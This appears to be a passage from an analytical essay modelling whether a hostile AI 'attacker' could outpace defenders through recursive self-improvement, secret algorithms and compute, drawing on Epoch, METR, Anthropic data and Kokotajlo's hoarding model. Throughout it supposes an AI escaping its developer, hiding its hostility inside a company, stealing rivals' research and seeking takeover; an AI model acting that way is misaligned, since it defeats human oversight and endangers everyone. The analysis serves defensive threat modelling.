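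In reply, Forethought points out that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. An AI could also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. An AI could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need few chips, such as better prompts.

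Small experiments help only if the ideas that work on small models also work on large ones. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave reasons to doubt that they do. Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold per year, or a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks much of the progress came from better data, including text written by other AIs. Much of the rest may come from a few inventions that help large models more than small ones.

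The main evidence for the second explanation is a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power for the same result. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continues up to the scale of recent large models, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times, and most of it comes from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the exact number is unreliable. But if it is even roughly right, much of the apparently steady stream of discoveries was the benefit of two old ones growing as companies bought more chips, which an attacker with a fixed number of chips could not repeat.

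Ho's argument both raises and lowers estimates of r. Many earlier estimates assumed that software becomes three times as efficient per year, and raising that figure to ten roughly doubles r. Crediting part of the progress to larger training runs lowers r. On balance, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15 percent.

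Cunningham and colleagues counter that companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected more chips every year. An AI that didn't expect more chips would look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do. Better data might also get around the limit, if an AI can write good training exercises without using many chips.

If experiments are the bottleneck, that helps the defender. An attacker then can't turn a lead in software into rapidly accelerating progress without also getting more computing power, which is harder to hide than a new algorithm.

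### How strong the loop is today

All of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that present data can help answer: if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing now, would AI progress keep accelerating on its own? In their model, it would if

(returns to research) × (extra research effort from a more capable AI) × (extra capability from better software) > 1

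They set the first term to 1, because software efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which makes the third term 6.5. The product is therefore above 1 if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

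The second term is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its AI, Claude, made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. The best Claude models have gained 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

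This conclusion is fragile because other published figures give very different results in the same formula. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop (above 1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| AI makes researchers 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 0.1 to 0.3 |
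| Software efficiency grows tenfold per year, not threefold | 1.2 |

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) draws on the same model to conclude that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the result with METR's survey. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

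If Naam is right, an attacker that depended on its own software research would slow down today, and a defender six months behind would gain on it in relative terms. If the last row is right, the gap would already be widening. The loop is also getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 probably understates how much the next point on the index would help. But research input may also be growing faster than they assume, which would weaken the loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

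An acceleration might also be limited to a few skills. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues think these skills could improve very quickly while others improve slowly. Breaking into a computer system also has a clear test of success, so an attacker could pull ahead in hacking while a general index showed little change.

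### What AI did for AI research in 2026

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is also weak evidence about speed. If that 26 percent of the work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old pace, research would have been 1.35 times as fast.

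*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

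If METR's figures are right, Anthropic made 2 years' worth of progress in one year with AI and would have made 1.2 without it. Each year, a defender without equally useful AI researchers would fall another 0.8 years' worth of progress behind an attacker that had them. A defender that got the same help six months later would lose ground only during those six months, unless the attacker's pace kept rising, and one year is too short a period to tell whether it would.

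Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to additional computing power and investment. Yet in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, since AI can contribute a lot to a new model without making progress any faster.

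If Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described their situations correctly, two leading companies got very different amounts of help from AI at the same time. An attacker could therefore pull ahead even if r is below 1, by making better use of AI researchers than the defender does.

In direct tests, AI models still struggle to do AI research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 research tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. In each task, an AI gets a working program or model and up to 12 hours on a high-end chip to improve it. The score is how much of the gap between the starting point and a perfect result the AI closes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 percent. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on tasks about pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model acquires most of its knowledge. Models often stopped early, tested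 the wrong ideas or tried to take shortcuts.

A perfect result is often impossible, so 29.7 percent does not mean that the AI is 29.7 percent as good as a human expert. The tasks are also much smaller than real projects. But the AI's weak results in pre-training suggest that an attacker could not yet rebuild itself from scratch without human help, which would give a defender more time. That could change quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9 percent.

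METR tested how a larger budget affects AI agents' progress at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have competed for years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per attempt. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each additional percent of speed. If this holds for research in general, an attacker would gain little from running many more copies of the same AI, and its lead would depend on having a better AI.

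In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects this kind of friction to continue. Lambert argues that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best human researchers get many improvements to work together. As a company adds agents and computing power, more of their work is repeated or lost. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

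If software efficiency grew linearly, the ratio between an attacker's efficiency and that of a defender six months behind would fall toward 1, which would help the defender. But the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by the same number of points each time efficiency is multiplied by a given factor. Linear growth on the index therefore means exponential growth in efficiency, and the ratio would stay constant.

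## A defender with more computing power and weaker software

The value of r predicts how the gap between two AIs changes when they have the same number of chips. A defender might have more chips than the attacker, for example if the attacker has escaped from its developer and runs on whatever hardware it can rent or steal. A defender whose software is a tenth as efficient needs ten times as many chips to run as many AI researchers as the attacker. But it needs less than a tenfold advantage in chips to keep pace with the attacker.

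### The compute advantage a defender needs

Each side follows the growth law dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β) with its own constant computing power C. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of that side's software, δC^λA^(λ−β). Let c be the defender's computing power divided by the attacker's, and let g be the software gap, the attacker's A divided by the defender's. The defender's growth rate divided by the attacker's is then

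c^λ / g^(λ−β)

and the defender gains ground while this is above 1. Taking the λ-th root and replacing β/λ with 1/r turns the condition into

c > g^(1−1/r)

If r is above 1, the gap keeps moving in whichever direction it first moves. A defender above the threshold narrows the gap, which lowers the threshold, so it gains faster and faster until it overtakes the attacker. If the defender is below the threshold, the gap widens and the threshold rises with it. The table shows the computing power the defender needs, as a multiple of the attacker's.

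| Software gap | r = 1.2 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 15.3 |

With a tenfold software gap and r = 2, a defender exactly at the threshold runs only about a third as many AI researchers as the attacker. It keeps pace because it can still make easy improvements that the attacker has already made. This holds even if the defender has to find every improvement itself.

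The threshold stays the same if both sides add chips at the same percentage rate, since that speeds both up equally. But C includes only the chips a side uses for AI research. If a defender has three times as many chips as the attacker but uses half of them to serve customers, its advantage is 1.5, not 3.

If experiments are the bottleneck, the defender needs even less extra computing power. Suppose, as in the estimate based on OpenAI's spending, that research input depends one third on the number of AI researchers and two thirds on computing power for experiments. Research input is then proportional to CA^(1/3), and the exponent on the gap changes from 1 − 1/r to 1/3 − 1/r. When r is below 3, this exponent is negative, so the defender begins to close the gap even without extra chips, and any lasting advantage in chips is enough for it to overtake the attacker.

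### Catching up in time

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r = 2, and let the attacker start with a software efficiency of 4 and the defender with 1. The threshold is then √4 = 2. With these values, the growth law makes 1/√A fall at a constant speed proportional to C. If the attacker's curve would go vertical after 12 months, which means that its software takes 3.5 months to double at first, then after t months

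attacker: 1/√A = 0.5 − t/24

defender: 1/√A = 1 − ct/24

| Month | Attacker's software | Gap if c = 1.5 | Gap if c = 2 | Gap if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 16 | 6.3 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 23 | 7.3 | 4 | 0.4 |

With 1.5 times the attacker's computing power, the defender falls further behind. With twice as much, its software stays four times worse forever. With three times as much, it draws level after six months and is far ahead a month later. But by the time it draws level, the attacker's software has improved from 4 to 16. If an attack becomes possible when the attacker's software reaches 10, the defender loses before it can catch up, even though the equation predicts that it will pull ahead.

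If c is above 2, the two expressions become equal after 12/(c − 1) months, which is when the defender catches up. A defender only slightly above that threshold catches up very late.

| Defender's compute advantage | Months until it draws level | Improvement in the attacker's software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 10.9 | 121-fold |
| 2.5 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 6 | 4-fold |
| 5 | 3 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3-fold |

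If the defender had 2.1 times the attacker's compute, the attacker would probably hit some limit on software, or win, before the defender caught up. Going from 2.1 to 3 times would help the defender much more than going from 5 to 10.

The threshold depends only on r, but the timing also depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r and the threshold for a fourfold gap are both still 2. But having three times the chips now speeds up research only 1.7-fold, and the attacker's software improves 28-fold, rather than fourfold, before the defender catches up. A defender therefore can't tell from an estimate of r alone whether it has enough chips to catch up in time.

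Chips also help more if they arrive early. If both sides in the example have equal computing power for the first six months, the gap grows from 4 to 9 and the threshold from 2 to 3. After nine months the gap is 25, and the defender needs five times the attacker's computing power to stop falling behind. Taking chips from the attacker raises c as well as adding chips to the defender does, and would also slow the attacker.

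### If returns are below one

When r is below 1, the starting gap stops mattering in the long run. The growth law then makes A^(β−λ) rise at a constant speed proportional to C^λ, and the starting values become negligible next to what each side has added since. The defender's software divided by the attacker's settles at

c^(r/(1−r))

If the defender has twice the attacker's chips, its software ends up twice as good as the attacker's when r = 0.5 and 16 times as good when r = 0.8. The advantage is much larger at r = 0.8 because better software also feeds back into research, and at that value the feedback is close to sustaining itself.

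Reaching that ratio takes time. If r is 0.8 (with λ = 1 and β = 1.25) and the defender starts with a tenfold software gap and twice the chips, the attacker's software improves a little over fourfold before the defender draws level. That is about as much as in the example with r = 2 and three times the chips, so a low r does not guarantee that the defender catches up early.

A defender with fewer chips is also at a disadvantage under the formula. If r = 0.8 and the defender has 60 percent of the attacker's computing power, a tenfold software gap shrinks at first but never falls below 7.7. Someone who watched only the early months could wrongly conclude that the defender would catch up.

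### How large software gaps get

The size of the software gap that a defender's extra computing power must make up for is partly an empirical question. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then converted each developer's effect on the score into the equivalent amount of computing power.

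By this measure, DeepSeek used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. If an attacker had a 60-fold lead, a defender would need twice as many chips as the attacker at r = 1.2 and almost eight times as many at r = 2. A lead this large may not exist among the most capable models, since Mertens and colleagues found the biggest differences among smaller ones. They estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly 10 and 9 times as efficient as small developers, but the error margins are so wide that the true advantage could be zero.

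Efficiency also varied a lot within each company. After adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile turned computing power into test performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. Some of this variation is deliberate, because companies specialize models for different purposes. But a defender could still easily misjudge the attacker's software by looking at only one of the attacker's models.

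Computing power mattered far more than software for the best models, accounting for 80 to 90 percent of their performance. The top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while advances shared across the field made computing power only 7.5 times as effective. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay in front without better access to chips, which favors a defender that has it.

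The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use a lot of computing power while answering. Outsiders estimated the training compute of many leading proprietary models, but the main result holds without them. People also did most of the research behind all of these models. Once AI does the research, a lead in software can produce further leads, and the share of performance that comes from software could rise.

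### The case for small budgets

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small, fixed budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the best. Lynch told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." If they are right, having fewer chips than the attacker would not necessarily make a defender lose.

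Their argument rests on diminishing returns to training compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A well-known fit to past models is

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective training compute, the number of computing operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The 1.7 stands for the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Ten times the effective compute reduces the rest of the loss by only 30 percent, and halving that part takes about 90 times the effective compute.

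Suppose two developers start with $1,000 each. Every year, hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing power 2.8 times as effective. One developer keeps its budget fixed, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold per year. The other multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, as the leading companies have done, so its effective compute grows 14-fold per year.

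The difference in loss starts at zero, peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The difference shrinks because the leader gets close to 1.7 first and has almost nothing left to gain, while the other developer continues to improve. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

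This result is consistent with the compute threshold, because the two calculations measure different things. After ten years, the leader has more than 300,000 times the other developer's effective compute, and that ratio still grows 3.6-fold every year. Only the difference in loss shrinks. The smaller developer therefore has almost the same prediction error as the leader, even though it has far fewer AI workers.

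The leading companies may also stop raising their spending. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs already cost about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, which companies will pay only if they expect enough revenue. In the *Meek Models* calculation, ending the growth in spending after five years hardly changes the gap in loss, because by then extra spending was reducing loss very little. On a measure without diminishing returns, stopping then would help the follower a great deal.

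The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best model available to customers for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) with the best model at any price. The difference in their MMLU-Pro scores shrank quickly. When the researchers compared models by size instead, the difference seemed to stay constant or grow. The price comparison is also weak evidence about a defender, because a company can use an expensive model to help make a cheap one, while a hostile attacker would not offer its best model to the defender.

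### Which abilities converge

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues showed that the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, let P(C) be any measure of performance that never falls as effective compute increases. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the other's by a smaller factor a, which is still above 1. They then ask whether

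P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)

goes to zero as the years t pass. If the measure has an upper limit, it always does, since both developers approach the same limit. If the measure has no upper limit, then under mild conditions the difference goes to zero only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which is extraordinarily slow. A measure that rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute is already much too fast, and on that measure the gap grows by the same amount each year.

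The same trend can look like convergence or divergence. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the AI completes 50 percent of the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same curve at 55 percent of the speed. Their assumptions give the following figures.

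| Years after both were level | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's advantage in success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 0 points |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 32 points |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 26 points |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 3 points |

After ten years, the follower has almost caught up on one-hour tasks. But by then the leader can do projects that would take a person about seven years of full-time work, while the follower can do only those that would take less than two weeks. If an attack requires only one-hour tasks, the defender ends up nearly as good as the attacker at them. If an attack is a long campaign that the defender has to understand and counter as a whole, the defender is worse off every year.

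Even a temporary gap between the two sides matters, because an attacker needs only one good opportunity. On every measure where they start and end level, one side is ahead for a period in between. In the table, that period includes the third year, when the difference is 32 points.

Success rates can also make important differences in defense look small. A defender that stops 99 percent of intrusions looks almost as good as one that stops 99.9 percent, but it lets through ten out of a thousand attempts instead of one. Under the usual relationship between loss and compute, each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The side whose compute grows faster therefore cuts its error rate faster, and this can continue indefinitely because the error rate never reaches zero.

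Both answers are correct for chess, depending on the opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a better chess program is no more useful for beating people. It is still more useful for beating another program. The usual model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one beats the other are the ratio of their strengths. (As Ord notes, the Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength.) In several board games, strength rises as a power of training compute, so if one side's compute grows faster, its share of the wins approaches 100 percent. This trend can stop once both sides approach perfect play.

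A fight between two AIs resembles the match between programs more than the match against the champion. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make an exception for adversarial settings, where the stronger side can look for situations its opponent has never encountered. They are also unsure whether their result applies to AIs that learn by trial and error or from data they produce themselves. Such AIs can learn things that no human text contains, so a limit on predicting human text might not apply to them.

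The defender has the best chance when its task can be finished. If a program contains 40 exploitable flaws and the defender repairs all of them, an attacker that is ten times better at finding flaws still finds none. Other tasks have no definite end. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker AI designed. In that case, even moderately greater ability is not enough for the defender.

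Pilz and colleagues also note that computing power remains useful when software has reached a limit, because the side with more chips can run more copies of its AI or run them faster. If both sides had the best possible software, a defender with three times the attacker's chips could run three times as many copies, which would help it watch more systems and repair more flaws at once.

### What secrecy does to the argument

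Both papers on small budgets assume that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. That was a fair assumption when AI companies published their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A hostile AI would have even less reason to share its methods.

Suppose, in the *Meek Models* example, that only the leader gets the yearly 2.8-fold gain from algorithms, and the developer with the fixed budget gets only the 1.4-fold gain from cheaper hardware.

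| Years | Difference in loss with shared algorithms | Difference in loss with secret algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If algorithms are kept completely secret, the gap peaks after almost six years instead of three, and after twenty years it is still larger than it ever gets when algorithms are shared. Fogelson and colleagues are right that the gap eventually closes if the follower keeps improving at some steady rate, but a gap that takes decades to close is as bad for a defender as one that never does.

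The rate of software progress is also very uncertain, and faster progress makes secrecy more valuable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 2-fold to 50-fold per year (80 percent range). The 2.8-fold gain in the example is near the bottom of that range.

Sharing an algorithm does not necessarily benefit everyone equally either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing power, and their combined effect was less than tenfold. Even allowing generously for improvements they did not test, they estimated that small models had become less than 100 times more efficient, while an earlier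 study had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. They attribute most of the difference to the two advances that Ho pointed to, which help more as training runs get larger.

If the attacker and the defender know the same algorithms, the side with the larger training runs gets more out of them. This weakens the case for small budgets but strengthens the position of a defender with many chips. A software gap measured on small models may therefore be a poor guide to the gap on large ones, and a defender that learned one of the attacker's methods could benefit from it more than the attacker does.

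Neither paper on small budgets includes AI that does its own research. In both, algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of which side is ahead. With recursive self-improvement, an attacker that keeps its discoveries secret could speed up, and the defender's progress would depend on its own research, its own chips and whatever it could learn about the attacker's methods. Cheaper hardware would be the only gain both sides still shared automatically, and over six months it would give the defender only 18 percent more computing power for the same money.

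## Kokotajlo's model of hoarded and shared ideas

How much a leader gains from secrecy depends on where its ideas come from. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could pull away from the rest of the world by keeping its discoveries secret. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that some project would become able to take over the world, even if AI progress was gradual and spread across many projects. In 2021 he withdrew a central step of the argument. The correction improves a follower's prospects, but much less if the leader is a hostile AI.

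### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but he denied that this would stop a single project from ending up ahead of all the others.

Kokotajlo began by estimating how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time. He applied the scale to countries at war and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. He concluded that at several points in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Thirty years of progress would take 3 years at 10 times the speed and 0.3 years at 100 times the speed, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could then be decisive.

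Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep one. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one organization for a few years. The company could cover its losses with investors' money, as DeepMind did when it was losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

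Kokotajlo's toy model shows that a project can pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoarded ideas and everything that anyone has published. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 900 ideas a year, while the leader finds 100 and publishes none. The leader gains 1,000 usable ideas and everyone else gains 900, so its lead grows by 100 ideas a year although it makes only a tenth of the discoveries. If projects with more ideas also discover new ones faster, the lead grows faster still.

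In Kokotajlo's illustration, the top companies stop publishing, and leaks, spying and sales cut the leader's advantage from one year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were only 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

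### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo corrected the mistake of treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time. A lead of 300 ideas is worth three years if the leader gains 100 ideas a year. If progress becomes ten times faster and the leader gains 1,000 a year, the same lead is worth less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead ten times as large, or 3,000 ideas.

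If every project in the toy model hoards all its ideas, the follower stays a fixed time behind the leader. Each project discovers ideas in proportion to the number it can use (p = 1), so the leader's lead in ideas grows while the ratio of its ideas to the follower's stays constant.

Kokotajlo thought the leader would more realistically find perhaps 10 percent of its new ideas itself and get the other 90 percent from public research. He compared public research to a strong wind that pushes two cars forward equally. The car in front gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

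One can calculate how much the lead shrinks. Suppose the leader and the follower both hoard their own discoveries and read the same publications. Published ideas add equally to both sides, so only private discoveries change the lead. Let s be the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself. If both sides make private discoveries in proportion to the ideas they can use, then each 1 percent increase in the leader's stock of ideas increases its lead by s percent, which gives

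lead in ideas ∝ (leader's stock of ideas)^s

In the following table, the leader starts with 1,000 usable ideas and gains 100 a year, while the follower has 700. In the other rows, the leader has 10,000 ideas and gains 1,000 a year. The lead in time is the lead in ideas divided by the number of ideas the leader currently gains per year.

| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Lead in ideas | Lead in time | Ratio of usable ideas |
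|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 36 months | 1.43 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 36 months | 1.43 |
| 50% | 950 | 11 months | 1.10 |
| 30% | 600 | 7 months | 1.06 |
| 10% | 380 | 4.5 months | 1.04 |

In the last row, the leader has more secrets than it started with, but its lead in time has shrunk by seven eighths. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

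Shared knowledge also explains why the most advanced economy does not keep pulling away from the others. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by 3 percent, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because human genetic improvements could not spread to the chimpanzee gene pool.

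Projects that share all their algorithms still differ in computing power and data, as Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

### Replies to the correction

Kokotajlo's review drew several replies, some of which weaken the correction. One reader asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He suggested checking whether the years needed for a decisive lead have fallen as fast as the number of new ideas per year has risen.

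The original argument still fails when the lead is measured in ideas. With the numbers above, 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 3 years at the faster pace, produces 3,000 ideas. A leader with 380 secret ideas is far short of that. But the defender is still at risk, despite the correction, if an attack needs far fewer ideas. Suppose 350 are enough because they include a reliable way into the defender's computers. The leader in the last row starts with too few but has enough by the end, even though its lead in time has fallen to 4.5 months.

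Another reader doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because spies still need time to get hired and win people's trust. If every secret stays secret for a year, a project that makes discoveries ten times as fast holds ten times as many secrets, and its lead in time doesn't shrink. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter. He thought it probably made a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but he did not know whether it would outweigh the shrinkage he had just described.

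This reply is weaker if AIs do the spying, because an AI could copy a rival's files in minutes and start testing the ideas in them the same day. The defender would then get more from each theft, but so would an attacker, and the attacker may be the better hacker.

Ideas may also get harder to find, which Kokotajlo believed but had not put into his model. This would help the follower if both sides hoard. A reader proposed a less reassuring version, in which every capability has its own supply of easy ideas, so a project that opens a new field makes rapid progress before anyone else has started. Kokotajlo replied that taking over the world may require many different capabilities, in which case sudden jumps by different projects would roughly average out. That would not apply to an attack that depends on one skill, though a defender that notices the new field early would also find plenty of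 easy ideas left there.

Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion. He still thought that a company would probably have a decisive lead if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The 30 percent row in the table shows a lead of only 600 ideas, a fifth of the 3,000 that his argument requires, because the table assumes a rival that does nearly as much secret research as the leader. If the other 70 percent of research is public and nobody else hoards anything, the leader adds 2,700 secret ideas to its original 300 while its stock grows from 1,000 to 10,000. This gives it exactly the 3,000 it needs to stay three years ahead. The exact match depends on the starting numbers, but the example shows that a leader's advantage can depend as much on what its rivals publish as on what it discovers.

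Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology, rather than by fighting, because it would still have no army. Usually, he imagined this happening after AIs that the company had built or bought had taken over the company.

### An attacker that reads everything and publishes nothing

Companies have reasons to share ideas even when they would rather keep them secret. Selling a product brings in money but may reveal how it works, and being known as the leading project attracts talent and investors. A hostile AI would care about these benefits only as far as they helped its plans. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* points out that an AI with a powerful enough discovery gains more by using it to take control than by selling it to someone with different goals. If the AI is still working inside a company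 that has not noticed its hostility, it doesn't need to earn money, because the company pays for its chips.

Such an attacker could still read everything others publish. If the defender publishes all its discoveries, the attacker loses much less of its lead than in Kokotajlo's corrected example. The next table uses the same starting point and again shows the lead in time after a tenfold speed-up.

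| Share of new ideas the attacker finds itself | If the defender also hoards its discoveries | If the defender publishes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| 30% | 7 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 58 months |

In the right-hand column, the attacker gets everything the defender discovers and shares nothing. If the attacker finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself, in the long run 10 percent of everything it knows is secret, and it has 1.11 times as many usable ideas as the defender. At 50 percent, it has twice as many. For a fixed share s, the ratio of the attacker's usable ideas to the defender's settles at 1/(1 − s), so the defender never catches up. If AI research makes the attacker's share rise toward 100 percent, the ratio grows without limit.

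The defenders could stop publishing, but this helps only if they keep sharing with one another. Suppose the attacker finds 300 ideas a year and seven defenders find 100 each.

| Who can use the defenders' discoveries | New ideas for the attacker | New ideas for each defender |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 |
| All defenders, but not the attacker | 300 | 700 |
| Only the defender that made the discovery | 300 | 100 |

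A closed alliance gains ideas more than twice as fast as the attacker. If each defender instead keeps its discoveries to itself, the attacker gains three times as many ideas as any of them, which is worse for the defenders than full openness.

Kokotajlo doubted that such alliances would be easy to form, because he thought AI progress depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. That matters less once AIs do the research and can exchange their results directly. A more serious problem is that the attacker needs to break into only one of the alliance's many members. The members also have to know whom to exclude. If the hostile AI works for one of the allied companies, it can read everything the alliance shares.

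Kokotajlo now heads the AI Futures Project. According to Lawfare, its policy roadmap *AI 2040* describes the United States and China being extremely open about their AI research to prevent a race. This openness would shrink either country's lead over the other. It would help against a hidden hostile AI only if it also revealed what the AIs themselves had discovered. Publishing only the research that people know about would give the attacker more information.

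Openness can also help a small attacker get ahead. Bostrom considers a case in which one last insight, added to a shared body of ideas, sets off an intelligence explosion. A group's chance of finding that insight first is then roughly proportional to its size, so an attacker that does 5 percent of the research has about a 5 percent chance. A small attacker would have a much lower chance if every group had to make all the earlier discoveries itself.

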